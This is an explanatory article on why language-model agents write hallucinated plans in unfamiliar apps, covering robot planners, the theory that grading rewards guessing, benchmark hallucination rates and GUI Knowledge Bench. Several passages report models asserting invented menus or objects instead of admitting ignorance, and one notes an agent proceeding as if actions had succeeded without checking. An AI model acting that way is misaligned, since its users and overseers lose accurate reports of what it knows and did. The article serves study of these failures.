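# Hallucinated task plans by language models in unfamiliar apps

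## How a language model plans a task in an app

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, and it can then answer questions, write code or explain how to do something. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model chooses and returns the results. Some agents work through a graphical user interface (GUI), the screens, menus and buttons that people use, so they can operate a phone, a desktop computer or a website on someone's behalf. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that this approach is attractive because a GUI gives access to most software, whereas many apps have no programming interface for an outside program to call. The drawback is that layouts differ between apps and change over time.

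For any task longer than a click or two, an agent needs a plan, a sequence of steps that the model writes before or during the task. In an unfamiliar app, the model may write a hallucinated plan, one that relies on something the app does not have, such as a menu or button, as if it existed. The common explanation is that the model lacks app knowledge, the facts about which functions a particular app has, where they are, and what each action leads to. The model may instead plan badly even when it has the facts, guess when it should admit ignorance, or misread the screen.

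### Predicting the next token

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give in its standard form:

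p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

A plan for an app comes out by the same procedure as a limerick. If the text so far is "To save this as a PDF, open the", then "File" is a very good continuation, because the help pages of a great many programs continue that way. Nothing in the formula refers to the app itself. Facts about the app can reach the prediction by two routes only: through training, or through whatever text and images the model receives as input. So a step can be highly probable as writing and impossible in the app. (Why training leaves models inclined to guess, when they could say that they don't know, is a further matter.)

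### The agent loop

A language model on its own can describe a click but can't perform one. *AppCopilot* (Fan, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes this limitation as a lack of interfaces for perceiving an environment and acting on it. The agent loop supplies these interfaces. After a person gives an instruction, the software captures the screen and passes it to the model, which reasons about it in text and then outputs an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The software performs the click, captures the new screen and passes that back. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes this cycle, which ends when the model stops requesting actions. On the first turn, the model often requests only a screenshot.

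Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, compress the loop into one line:

aₜ ~ π(g, oₜ, mₜ)

Here g is the user's goal, oₜ is the current view of the interface, mₜ is whatever the agent has kept from earlier steps, and aₜ is the next action, which the model π samples from its probabilities. The view may be a screenshot or text, such as the tree of elements from which a browser builds a web page, or the accessibility tree that apps provide for screen readers. The text names controls explicitly, but it can be very long and is often incomplete. A trajectory is the record of one attempt at a task, with screens and actions in order. A transition is a single piece of a trajectory, consisting of a screen, an action and the resulting screen. Transitions are the natural unit of app knowledge because each one records what some control does.

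The loop lets an agent notice its mistakes but doesn't guarantee that it will. Current models can return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. According to *Computer use tool*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the software should run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, after which Claude replans. The same page warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result, and recommends explicitly instructing it to look at a screenshot after each step.

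### Fixed plans and revised plans

An agent can write its whole plan at the start and then carry it out, or it can reconsider the remaining steps after each new screen. A plan fixed at the start relies on assumptions about screens the model has not yet seen, and these have to come from training or supplied notes. An agent that revises its plan can replace some of these assumptions with what it observes. It still has to choose an action before seeing where it leads, and a wrong choice may waste several steps or be hard to undo.

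In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of fixed plans on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software. Three fairly small open models each wrote one plan per task and reused it in repeated runs, with random token sampling turned off. OpenCUA completed 18.8% of tasks in all three runs, compared with 12.5% when it replanned each time with sampling on. Most of that gain came from turning off sampling, which alone raised the figure to 18.0%. For a version of Qwen, the figure barely changed, from 22.2% to 21.9%. At best, a fixed plan makes an agent more consistent in following whatever the plan contains.

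*ActionEngine* (2026) describes an agent that uses a stored map of the app to write an entire plan as a program in a single call to the model. The agent falls back on the step-by-step loop when the program hits an error or the map lacks an operation. Revising the plan step by step also has a weakness. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that most agents choose an action from a view of the screen captured before they began to reason, and the screen may have changed by the time the action runs.

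### What a single screenshot leaves out

Revising the plan after every screen does not solve the problem, because each screen shows very little of the app. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues model the situation as a partially observable decision process, in which the computer has a full state, the agent receives only an observation such as a screenshot, and a transition function determines how each action changes the state. The agent never receives the transition function, so it must infer what the app's controls do from their labels and icons alone.

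In an ordinary app, the user can't see other screens or the contents of closed menus. Some controls appear only after the user selects something, or depend on a setting three levels down. Trying everything is impractical, because if each screen offered ten controls, there would be 10,000 sequences of four clicks. People who know an app don't search it this way because they remember where things are.

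To illustrate the kinds of failure, suppose a model is working in an unfamiliar notes app. A note called "Lease" is open, and the user asks the model to save it as a PDF. The screen shows the note's text, a back arrow, a share icon and a three-dot button. The only way to get a PDF is to tap the three dots, choose Print, and then choose "Save as PDF" in the print window. The share icon creates a web link, and a screen deep in the settings exports all notes at once as plain text.

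The plan "Open the File menu, choose Export, select PDF" is hallucinated because the app has no File menu and no PDF export function, though many other programs have both.

A plan can be impossible to carry out as written even if every control in it exists. For example, "Tap the three dots, choose Print, choose Save as PDF" fails if the user has locked the note and the app disables printing until someone enters the passcode. Such plans are called infeasible, a category that also includes most hallucinated plans and any others that fail because a permission or a step is missing.

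The third plan is "Open Settings, choose Export all notes, save the file". Each step works and the app reports success, but the user ends up with a folder of text files. The plan is ineffective, meaning that an agent can carry it out but it does not reach the goal. It may be the most troublesome of the three in practice, because the screen shows no error.

An agent that doesn't know an app keeps PDF export under Print is missing information that the screen doesn't show. Trying to tap a "File menu" on a screen without one is a different error, because the agent can see that the menu isn't there.

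The outcome alone rarely shows whether a model planned badly because it reasoned poorly or because it lacked knowledge of the app. *BEAP-Agent* (2026), which proposes an agent that can back out of a wrong path and revise its plan, names weak planning ability as the main reason GUI agents fail, and adds that models lack precise and detailed knowledge for many GUI tasks. A model that reasons well but does not know about the Print window would produce the same bad plan as one that knows about it but reasons poorly. Separating the two causes requires an experiment that supplies the missing knowledge and changes nothing else.

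### Two senses of "grounding"

The literature describes many of these failures as failures of "grounding", a word with two meanings. In work on GUI agents, it usually means finding a control on the screen, which is more clearly called element location. Bai and colleagues write of grounding a decision to "an executable element or coordinate". For example, a model that has decided to tap the three dots must then output their position. Fan and colleagues treat element location as a separate problem from planning a long task. They are right, because an agent that can locate every control on the screen may still plan to use a menu that doesn't exist.

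The other sense of "grounding" comes from robotics. *Bridging Language and Action* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of robots that take spoken or written instructions, uses the word to mean tying language to what the robot perceives and can do. A plan is grounded in this sense if it fits the actual state and functions of the environment where it will be carried out. Hallucinated plans don't fit, and researchers measured this failure in simulated houses and real kitchens before they studied it in apps.

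### The robot planners of 2022

In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (January 2022) tested whether a language model could plan household chores without being trained for it. They used VirtualHome, a simulated house that accepts 47,522 distinct action steps, such as walking to the living room or opening the fridge. The model received one worked example and the name of a new task, such as "make breakfast", and wrote the steps. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task. The simulator separately checked whether the plan could run. The plan had to use allowed actions and known objects in a possible order, such as opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

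The judges called plans by the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at that point, correct 77.86% of the time, compared with 70.05% for plans written by people. However, only 7.79% of GPT-3's plans could run. Being able to run also does not show that a plan is good. GPT-2, a much smaller model, wrote plans that could run 39.40% of the time, mostly because it ignored the task and repeated the example.

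The model knew more about houses than that 7.79% suggests. Some plans failed only because of wording, as when the model wrote "open TV" and the simulator required "switch on TV". The model never saw the house, and other failures were more like the File menu example. Huang and colleagues describe how a model asked to order a pizza may assume it is sitting at a computer and plan to click through a shop's checkout, when the closest actions the simulator supports are walking to the computer, switching it on and typing.

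To fix this, the researchers replaced each step, as the model wrote it, with the allowed action closest in meaning, and let the model continue from there. GPT-3's plans now ran 73.05% of the time, but the share that people judged correct fell to 66.13%. This was partly because the closest allowed action could be a poor match for a compound step, such as brushing teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste, and partly because the simulator lacked some of the actions a task needed. As a result, some plans that previously could not run now ran but missed the goal.

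Ahn and colleagues, working with a real robot in an office kitchen at Google, added a check on the present situation. Their system, SayCan, holds a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". For each skill the language model scores how likely it is to be a useful next step for the instruction. A second model, trained on the robot's attempts, estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the current state. SayCan multiplies the two, runs the skill with the highest product, and repeats until the best choice is "done". Suppose the instruction is "bring me an apple" and no apple is in view. With invented numbers:

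| Skill | Language model's score | Chance it works now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

On its own, the language model would have the robot reach for an apple that isn't there. When the model's score for each skill is multiplied by that skill's chance of success, the robot looks for an apple first. Once it has found one, the chance of picking it up successfully rises, and that skill can be chosen next.

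Over 101 instructions, human raters accepted 84% of SayCan's plans, against 67% when the system used only the language model's score. *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) describes this as halving the errors, from 33% to 16%. Both versions chose only from the list of skills, so neither could invent one, and the gain comes entirely from SayCan's estimate of what would work at that moment. The gain was largest on instructions that tested awareness of the robot's current state, for instance by starting with the task partly done. Raters accepted 64% of SayCan's plans for these and 18% of the baseline's, though there were only 11 such instructions. On 15 instructions that spelled out the required steps in plain terms, both versions scored 93%.

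Google's team wrote the list of skills themselves and collected 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months to train the robot to perform them. An agent that opens an unfamiliar notes app has no list of the app's functions and no estimate of which ones would work.

### When the scene contradicts the task

Giving a model a list of the available objects does not always prevent hallucinated plans, as a later experiment in VirtualHome showed. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a task and a written list of the objects in a scene, and asked for the goals a robot should pursue, in a formal notation. Their 2,574 prompts, for VirtualHome and a second simulator, contained deliberate mismatches between the task and the scene. In the most severe kind, the scene had none of the objects the task needed, so the right response was to give no plan. For example, the task was to wash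 clothes in the washing machine, but the scene contained a table, a cupboard and a plate.

With the original, matching prompts in VirtualHome, 1.0% of the objects in GPT-4o's output did not exist in the scene. With the contradictory prompts, the share rose to 36.8%. It rose from 2.1% to 14.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0 to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most resistant model. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced more absent objects with its reasoning mode on (36.0%) than with it off (18.4%). One small model, a version of Qwen, wrote in its reasoning that the washing machine was not on the list but was "implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

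These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they answered in one pass, without correction. When the researchers told the model which objects were missing and asked again, the error rate fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma-2-9b. Lack of knowledge cannot explain these errors, because the input contained the relevant fact.

Plans could still be bad even when they invented no objects. Among outputs without invented objects, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined or returned an empty plan in 73.71% of the contradictory cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 66.44%, and Llama-3.3-70B in only 18.99%. In the rest, the models used whatever objects were available. For example, one model turned on the shower when told to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom that had none.

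## Why a model guesses at menus it does not know

When a model does not know where an app keeps a setting, it often writes a false location instead of "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text, produces false statements about facts the text rarely mentions. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model so that it answers questions usefully and, ideally, admits when it has no answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing.

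"Why Language Models Hallucinate" describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper's other examples include dissertation titles and letter counting, so applying its theory to menus is an inference, and some of the theory's assumptions fit menus badly.

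### From judging statements to writing them

If every sentence in the training text were true, a model could avoid errors by copying that text word for word or by always writing "I don't know". Neither would reproduce the overall distribution of the text, which is the aim of pretraining. The theory concerns models that approximate that distribution well.

To find out how often such a model errs, the researchers compare writing statements with judging them. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then they imagine a yes-or-no test. Half its statements come from the training text and are valid, and the other half are random picks from E. A language model can serve as the judge. If it gives a statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Let err_iiv be the share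 of wrong verdicts ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?") and err the share of errors in what the model writes. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Wrong verdicts come in two kinds, and both lead to errors in writing. The first is an error judged valid. The model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write it at least that often. The second is a valid statement that falls below the threshold. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text. If the model imitates the text well, about 30% of what it writes will also fall below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% will be errors, because each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E| and errors vastly outnumber valid statements. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

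The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the training text above the threshold and the share of the model's own writing above it. Kalai and colleagues compare this to checking whether a weather forecaster's average predicted chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if there were a gap, the model could fit its training text better by scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down.

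A well-calibrated base model must make errors wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so it can't use other birthdays to work out one that wasn't in its training data.

### Facts that the training text gives once

For facts without a pattern, the theory gives a more concrete bound. It assumes that each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of possible answers and independent of every other question. The training text contains N examples, some of which may be "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

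err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by N. The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it only once. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, about a fifth of the birds still to come should belong to species not yet on the list. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday facts in a training text appear only once (a singleton rate of 20%), a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A calibrated model can provably have an error rate very close to the singleton rate, so this lower bound could not be much higher. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai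 and Vempala, 2023) gave an earlier version of the bound that did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

To apply the bound to menus with invented numbers, suppose the training text has 100 million statements about where apps keep their settings. Each setting has 50 plausible locations, 49 of them wrong, and 20% of the statements concern a setting whose location appears nowhere else. With perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.041 − 0.015, or about 0.14, so a base model would give a wrong location at least 14% of the time.

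The third term shrinks slowly. For a single app with 10,000 such statements, it is still 0.90, which puts the bound below zero. The theorem therefore applies to a large set of facts about many apps and can't give an error rate for one small app. It also assumes that people ask about settings as often as the training text mentions them. Users of a little-documented app will ask about settings that the text rarely or never mentions, so the error rate should be higher.

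Menus also differ from birthdays in that they follow conventions. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, explains that the 2023 result assumes every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. A looser version of the assumption allows these chances to differ by a limited factor. For an unknown desktop program, though, "Export to PDF is in the File menu" is far more likely to be true than "Export to PDF is in the Help menu". Across many apps, a model that has learned the convention will do much better than random guessing. Its errors will be concentrated in apps that break the convention, such as a notes app that puts PDF export under Print.

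In the theory, errors come from false statements in the training text as well as from rare facts. For apps, the false statements would include help pages that describe an older version (again an inference). A model may also make errors because it is poor at the task. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text before it answers, spelled the word out and counted one. Kalai and colleagues treat V3's error as a weakness of the model, since the two models' training data was probably similar. A model could make a mistaken plan for the same kind of reason, even when it has every fact it needs.

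### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues think that tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, however small, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Answering then pays only when the chance of being right is above t. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, which does not match its own formula.) Suppose a model must name the menu that contains a setting. These are its expected scores:

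| Chance that the answer is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, with no convention to go by | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 |
| 60%, with a weak convention | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90%, with a strong convention | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, even the 5% guess beats "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and even there admitting ignorance may score below a flawed answer. Agents' success rates create a similar incentive to guess on any task that an agent can complete, because stopping to admit ignorance counts as a failure, just as clicking the wrong menu does.

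This part of the theory is weaker as an explanation of how real models behave. The arithmetic shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how strongly benchmark scores influence post-training. The paper also has no experiment comparing a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers to one trained without it. Searching for the missing fact reduces the problem but leaves the incentive in place, since a model whose search fails still gains by guessing.

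### A familiar name and a missing fact

Post-training can teach a model to decline only if the model has an internal signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

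They then used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many components, each active on relatively few inputs. Across all four categories, one component was active almost only for known names and another almost only for unknown ones. For instance, the first responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the second to the made-up "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these components affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model answered 100 questions about unknown items. Boosting the "unknown" component made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma decline almost every time, and preventing the model from producing it greatly reduced refusals. Boosting the "known" component reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were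 weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had found the components in the base model, but the same components controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that post-training used a signal that pretraining had already created.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, has a related mechanism. Components that lead it to decline are active by default in a conversation, and components for familiar names suppress them. The model declines to say which sport the unfamiliar "Michael Batkin" plays, but when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it names a famous one he did not write. Some of the components for familiar names are active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them strongly enough makes the model decline. These interventions often have to be much stronger than the model's normal activity, so the components are probably only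 part of the mechanism.

Something similar could happen with apps, although these experiments did not involve menus. The name of a popular photo editor appears thousands of times in a model's training data, but a setting deep in its preferences may not appear at all. If the familiar name suppresses the model's tendency to decline to answer, the model will produce the most plausible menu path. An obscure app's name should be less likely to have this effect, so the worst cases may be rarely mentioned functions of famous apps.

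### How often the leading models guess

Guessing is avoidable under the theory. A program that answers from a fixed list, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never invents anything. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, because post-training can sacrifice calibration to reduce false statements.

Recent models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, estimates this by asking factual questions about law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals. According to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in late October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11%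 for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

These percentages don't show how much each model knows. The table shows roughly what happens in 100 questions, calculated from the firm's accuracy figures, hallucination rates and net scores. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

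| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers and the most wrong ones. Argon is rarely wrong but leaves half the questions without a full answer. Neither behaviour is better for every purpose. A low guessing rate doesn't show that a model knows much. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

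The net score deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose. A model that maximises this score will answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and some of those answers will be false. Some guessing is therefore sensible even under a penalty. Artificial Analysis counts this test towards its overall ranking of models, so at least one prominent leaderboard now gives developers a reason to teach models to abstain. When the firm launched the test in November 2025, it reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero. By late October 2026, Carbon scored 54 on a harder version.

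Hallucination rates also depend on the questions asked. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%, whereas Artificial Analysis measured 50%. A model's rate on factual questions can't predict how often it will invent a menu. The gap between 4% and 59% does show that leading developers' models differ greatly in how readily they guess, which would be hard to explain if guessing were an inevitable result of how language models work.

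### Ten steps in a row

A plan gives a model many chances to guess wrong. If a task needs ten steps, each has a 90% chance of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty steps, it is about 12%. For a 90% chance of getting all ten steps right, each step would need about a 99% chance. Yann LeCun has used a similar calculation to argue that models which generate text token by token must become more likely to make errors as their answers get longer.

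The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but steps in an app are often closely related. Missing one fact, such as the existence of a Print window, can make several steps wrong at once, and knowing the app's layout can make them all right. If a model gets every step right in 90% of attempts and every step wrong in the rest, each step is right 90% of the time and the model completes the task 90% of the time. With the same accuracy per step, a model that makes exactly one error in every attempt never completes the task. A 90% chance of getting each step right is therefore compatible with any success rate between 0 and 90%.

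Feedback from the screen further improves the odds, because an agent can notice a wrong step and try again. Suppose it detects 80% of its mistakes, can undo each one it detects, and gets one more attempt with the same 90% chance. Each step now succeeds with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.972, and all ten steps succeed about 75% of the time. If the agent detected every mistake, all ten would succeed about 90% of the time.

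These numbers overstate the agent's likely performance. A second guess may be worse than the first if the agent still doesn't know where the function is, though ruling out one menu leaves fewer to try. The agent also can't undo some actions, such as sending a message. If the plan is merely ineffective, the screen shows no error, and the agent's chance of noticing may be far below 80%. Feedback helps most with hallucinated controls.

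### The claim that models cannot understand the world

A stronger explanation for bad plans is that autoregressive models, which write token by token, "cannot essentially understand the real world", in the words of the paper on MapAgent, an agent for phone apps. If this were the main cause, giving a model facts about an app would not help much.

The fact that models produce one token at a time only weakly supports the claim. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their bound applies to any model that fits the distribution of its training text, whatever order it writes in. The data that models learn from provides a better argument for the claim.

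The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) with the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more symbols the learner doesn't understand. Harnad concluded that some symbols have to be connected to the world through the senses. Others can then be learned from descriptions, so a person who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

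In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn that relation. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and begins to answer in place of one person. It does well at small talk. Then the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon from sticks. The octopus can't give useful help because it has never seen a stick or a bear.

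The argument is strong for a model that has learned about buttons only from text. Such a model can repeat that a share icon creates a link without being able to recognise the icon or the screen that follows. But Bender and Koller limit their claim to training on form alone, and accept that a system might learn meaning if its data also connected language to something outside it. Many of today's agents have been trained on such data. ByteDance's UI-TARS (2025), for example, learned from many screenshots and from its own attempts at tasks on hundreds of virtual machines. A screenshot links the word "Print" to something on a screen, and an attempt links a click on it to the window that opens. It is still disputable whether this amounts to understanding in Bender and Koller's sense, because an app's response to a click is not a speaker's intention.

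The claim has a more practical problem when applied to plans in apps. A general inability to understand the world should affect well-documented and little-documented apps alike. Yet models seldom err about facts that their training text repeats often, as Kalai and colleagues note with Einstein's birthday, and the same should hold for the Print command in a popular word processor. The octopus, too, could have passed on correct instructions for making a weapon if the islanders had often discussed them. These arguments also leave out a limit of training on screens and actions, which can teach a model what menus are and how print windows usually behave, but not where an app it has never encountered keeps its PDF export. Even a person who has used computers for thirty years would not know that on first opening the app.

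## Testing what models know about apps: GUI Knowledge Bench

*GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input, with 3,483 questions about 292 apps. The apps run on Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web. The researchers suspected that agents fail largely because these models lack knowledge of interfaces, and that training them to operate apps adds little of that knowledge.

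The benchmark has only about 12 questions per app, too few to measure how well a model knows any one app. Most of the apps are well known, including Word, Photoshop, WhatsApp and Chrome, so the scores mainly reflect what models know about familiar software. Scores would presumably be lower for obscure apps.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Interface knowledge covers what controls do, what state they are in and what their arrangement means. One sample question is about how to get more controls for aligning objects in a graphics editor. The answer is to select more than one object, and the wrong options include double-clicking the alignment button. A model has to know how such programs behave, because the extra controls aren't on the screen yet.

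Interaction knowledge means knowing how an action changes the screen. In some questions, the model receives a screenshot with an action marked on it, such as a click, and picks the resulting screen from four candidates. For the notes app described earlier, it would have to know that tapping the three dots opens a menu. Other questions give the model the screens before and after an action. In some of these it names the type of action, and in others it is given the type and picks the details, such as where the click landed or what text the user typed.

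Procedure knowledge means judging from screenshots whether a task is finished and putting a task's steps in order. One question asks whether the Freeform app's icon is gone from the Dock, the row of app icons on a Mac. The screenshots show that the user removed a different app, but three leading models of 2025 answered yes.

Shi and colleagues tried to test knowledge of apps separately from other abilities. In the interface questions, a red dot or box marks the relevant part of the screenshot, because a model that can't find a button may still be able to identify what it does. With multiple-choice questions, the model only has to judge the options given, not write a plan or keep track of a long task. They also used a version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, to discard questions that it could answer without the picture.

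The separation is only partial. The models reason step by step before they answer, so good reasoning can make up for some missing knowledge. Questions about where a click landed also test perception, because the wrong options are nearby positions.

### The scores

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, scored highest overall at 73.30%. The table compares it with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and with GLM-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that did badly on most of the questions.

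| What the model has to do | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: recognise the current state | 83.03% | 74.77% | 49.54% |
| Interface: say what a control does | 84.12% | 81.52% | 48.10% |
| Interface: interpret the layout | 88.39% | 82.58% | 53.55% |
| Interaction: predict the next screen | 74.83% | 49.83% | 27.07% |
| Interaction: name the type of action | 75.98% | 70.19% | 17.55% |
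| Interaction: pick the action's parameters | 45.75% | 43.33% | 35.53% |
| Procedure: judge whether the task is done | 69.45% | 70.30% | 28.98% |
| Procedure: put the steps in order | 95.47% | 91.56% | 91.91% |
| Overall | 73.30% | 66.53% | 38.10% |

The 45.75% that o3 scored on action parameters is a poor result. A model that knew only about 28% of the answers and guessed at random among four options for the rest would score about the same. But the score probably depends heavily on which wrong options are offered. In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, o3 scored 60.31% on these questions, and the lower figure comes from the February 2026 revision. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 dropped by similar amounts. The models were the same, so the questions or the scoring must have changed.

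A low score doesn't always mean that knowledge is missing, either. ByteDance built UI-TARS-1.5-7B by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to operate apps, and it scores 44.27% overall, against 45.16% for the original. On predicting the next screen, it drops from 51.72% to 22.24%, which is below chance. So much practice seems unlikely to have erased what the model knew about the effects of clicks. Shi and colleagues noticed that UI-TARS often ignored the marks on the screenshots, or reasoned towards one option and then gave another, so some of its errors are failures to follow the test's instructions.

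### Ordering steps and writing them

The ordering questions give away most of what makes planning hard in an unfamiliar app. Suppose a model receives three shuffled steps for the notes app: "choose Save as PDF", "tap the three dots" and "choose Print". It can sort them with hardly any knowledge of the app, because menus usually come before the things inside them. To write the plan itself, it would have to know that PDF export is under Print, and the question has already supplied that fact. A model that would have invented a File menu never gets the chance. (Some questions about short tasks do ask the model to fill in a missing step, with wrong steps among the options.)

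GLM-4.5's results fit this explanation. It was close to chance at predicting the next screen but ordered steps as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to filter out ordering questions that a model could solve without the screenshot, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets only 48.87% of the ordering questions right even with the screenshot. A better model could probably answer many of the remaining questions from the wording alone.

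Shi and colleagues tested how much the answer options helped models on the interface questions. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on their order. But scores fell sharply when the models had to answer in their own words. o3 dropped from 85.16% to 55–57%, GPT-5 from 85.16% to 52–55%, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 79.19% to 47–49%. The ranges reflect differences in which model graded the answers.

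Lucky guesses can't account for the whole gap. Even if o3 could narrow every question it didn't know to two options and then guess, a score of 85.16% would mean that it knew about 70% of the answers. Strict grading may explain some of the gap, as may questions like "Which statement is correct?", which make little sense without the statements. But much of it is probably because recognising a fact is easier than recalling it. An agent has to recall facts to write a plan, so the multiple-choice scores overstate the knowledge it can use.

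### Adding a plan to the task

Shi and colleagues also tested whether extra knowledge helps an agent complete tasks. They ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks, and added a written plan to each task description. The agent completed 24.81% of tasks at the first attempt without a plan, 27.59% with plans by GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), 28.20% with plans written by people, and 30.79% with plans by o3. GPT-4o and o3 wrote their plans from the task instructions, without looking anything up.

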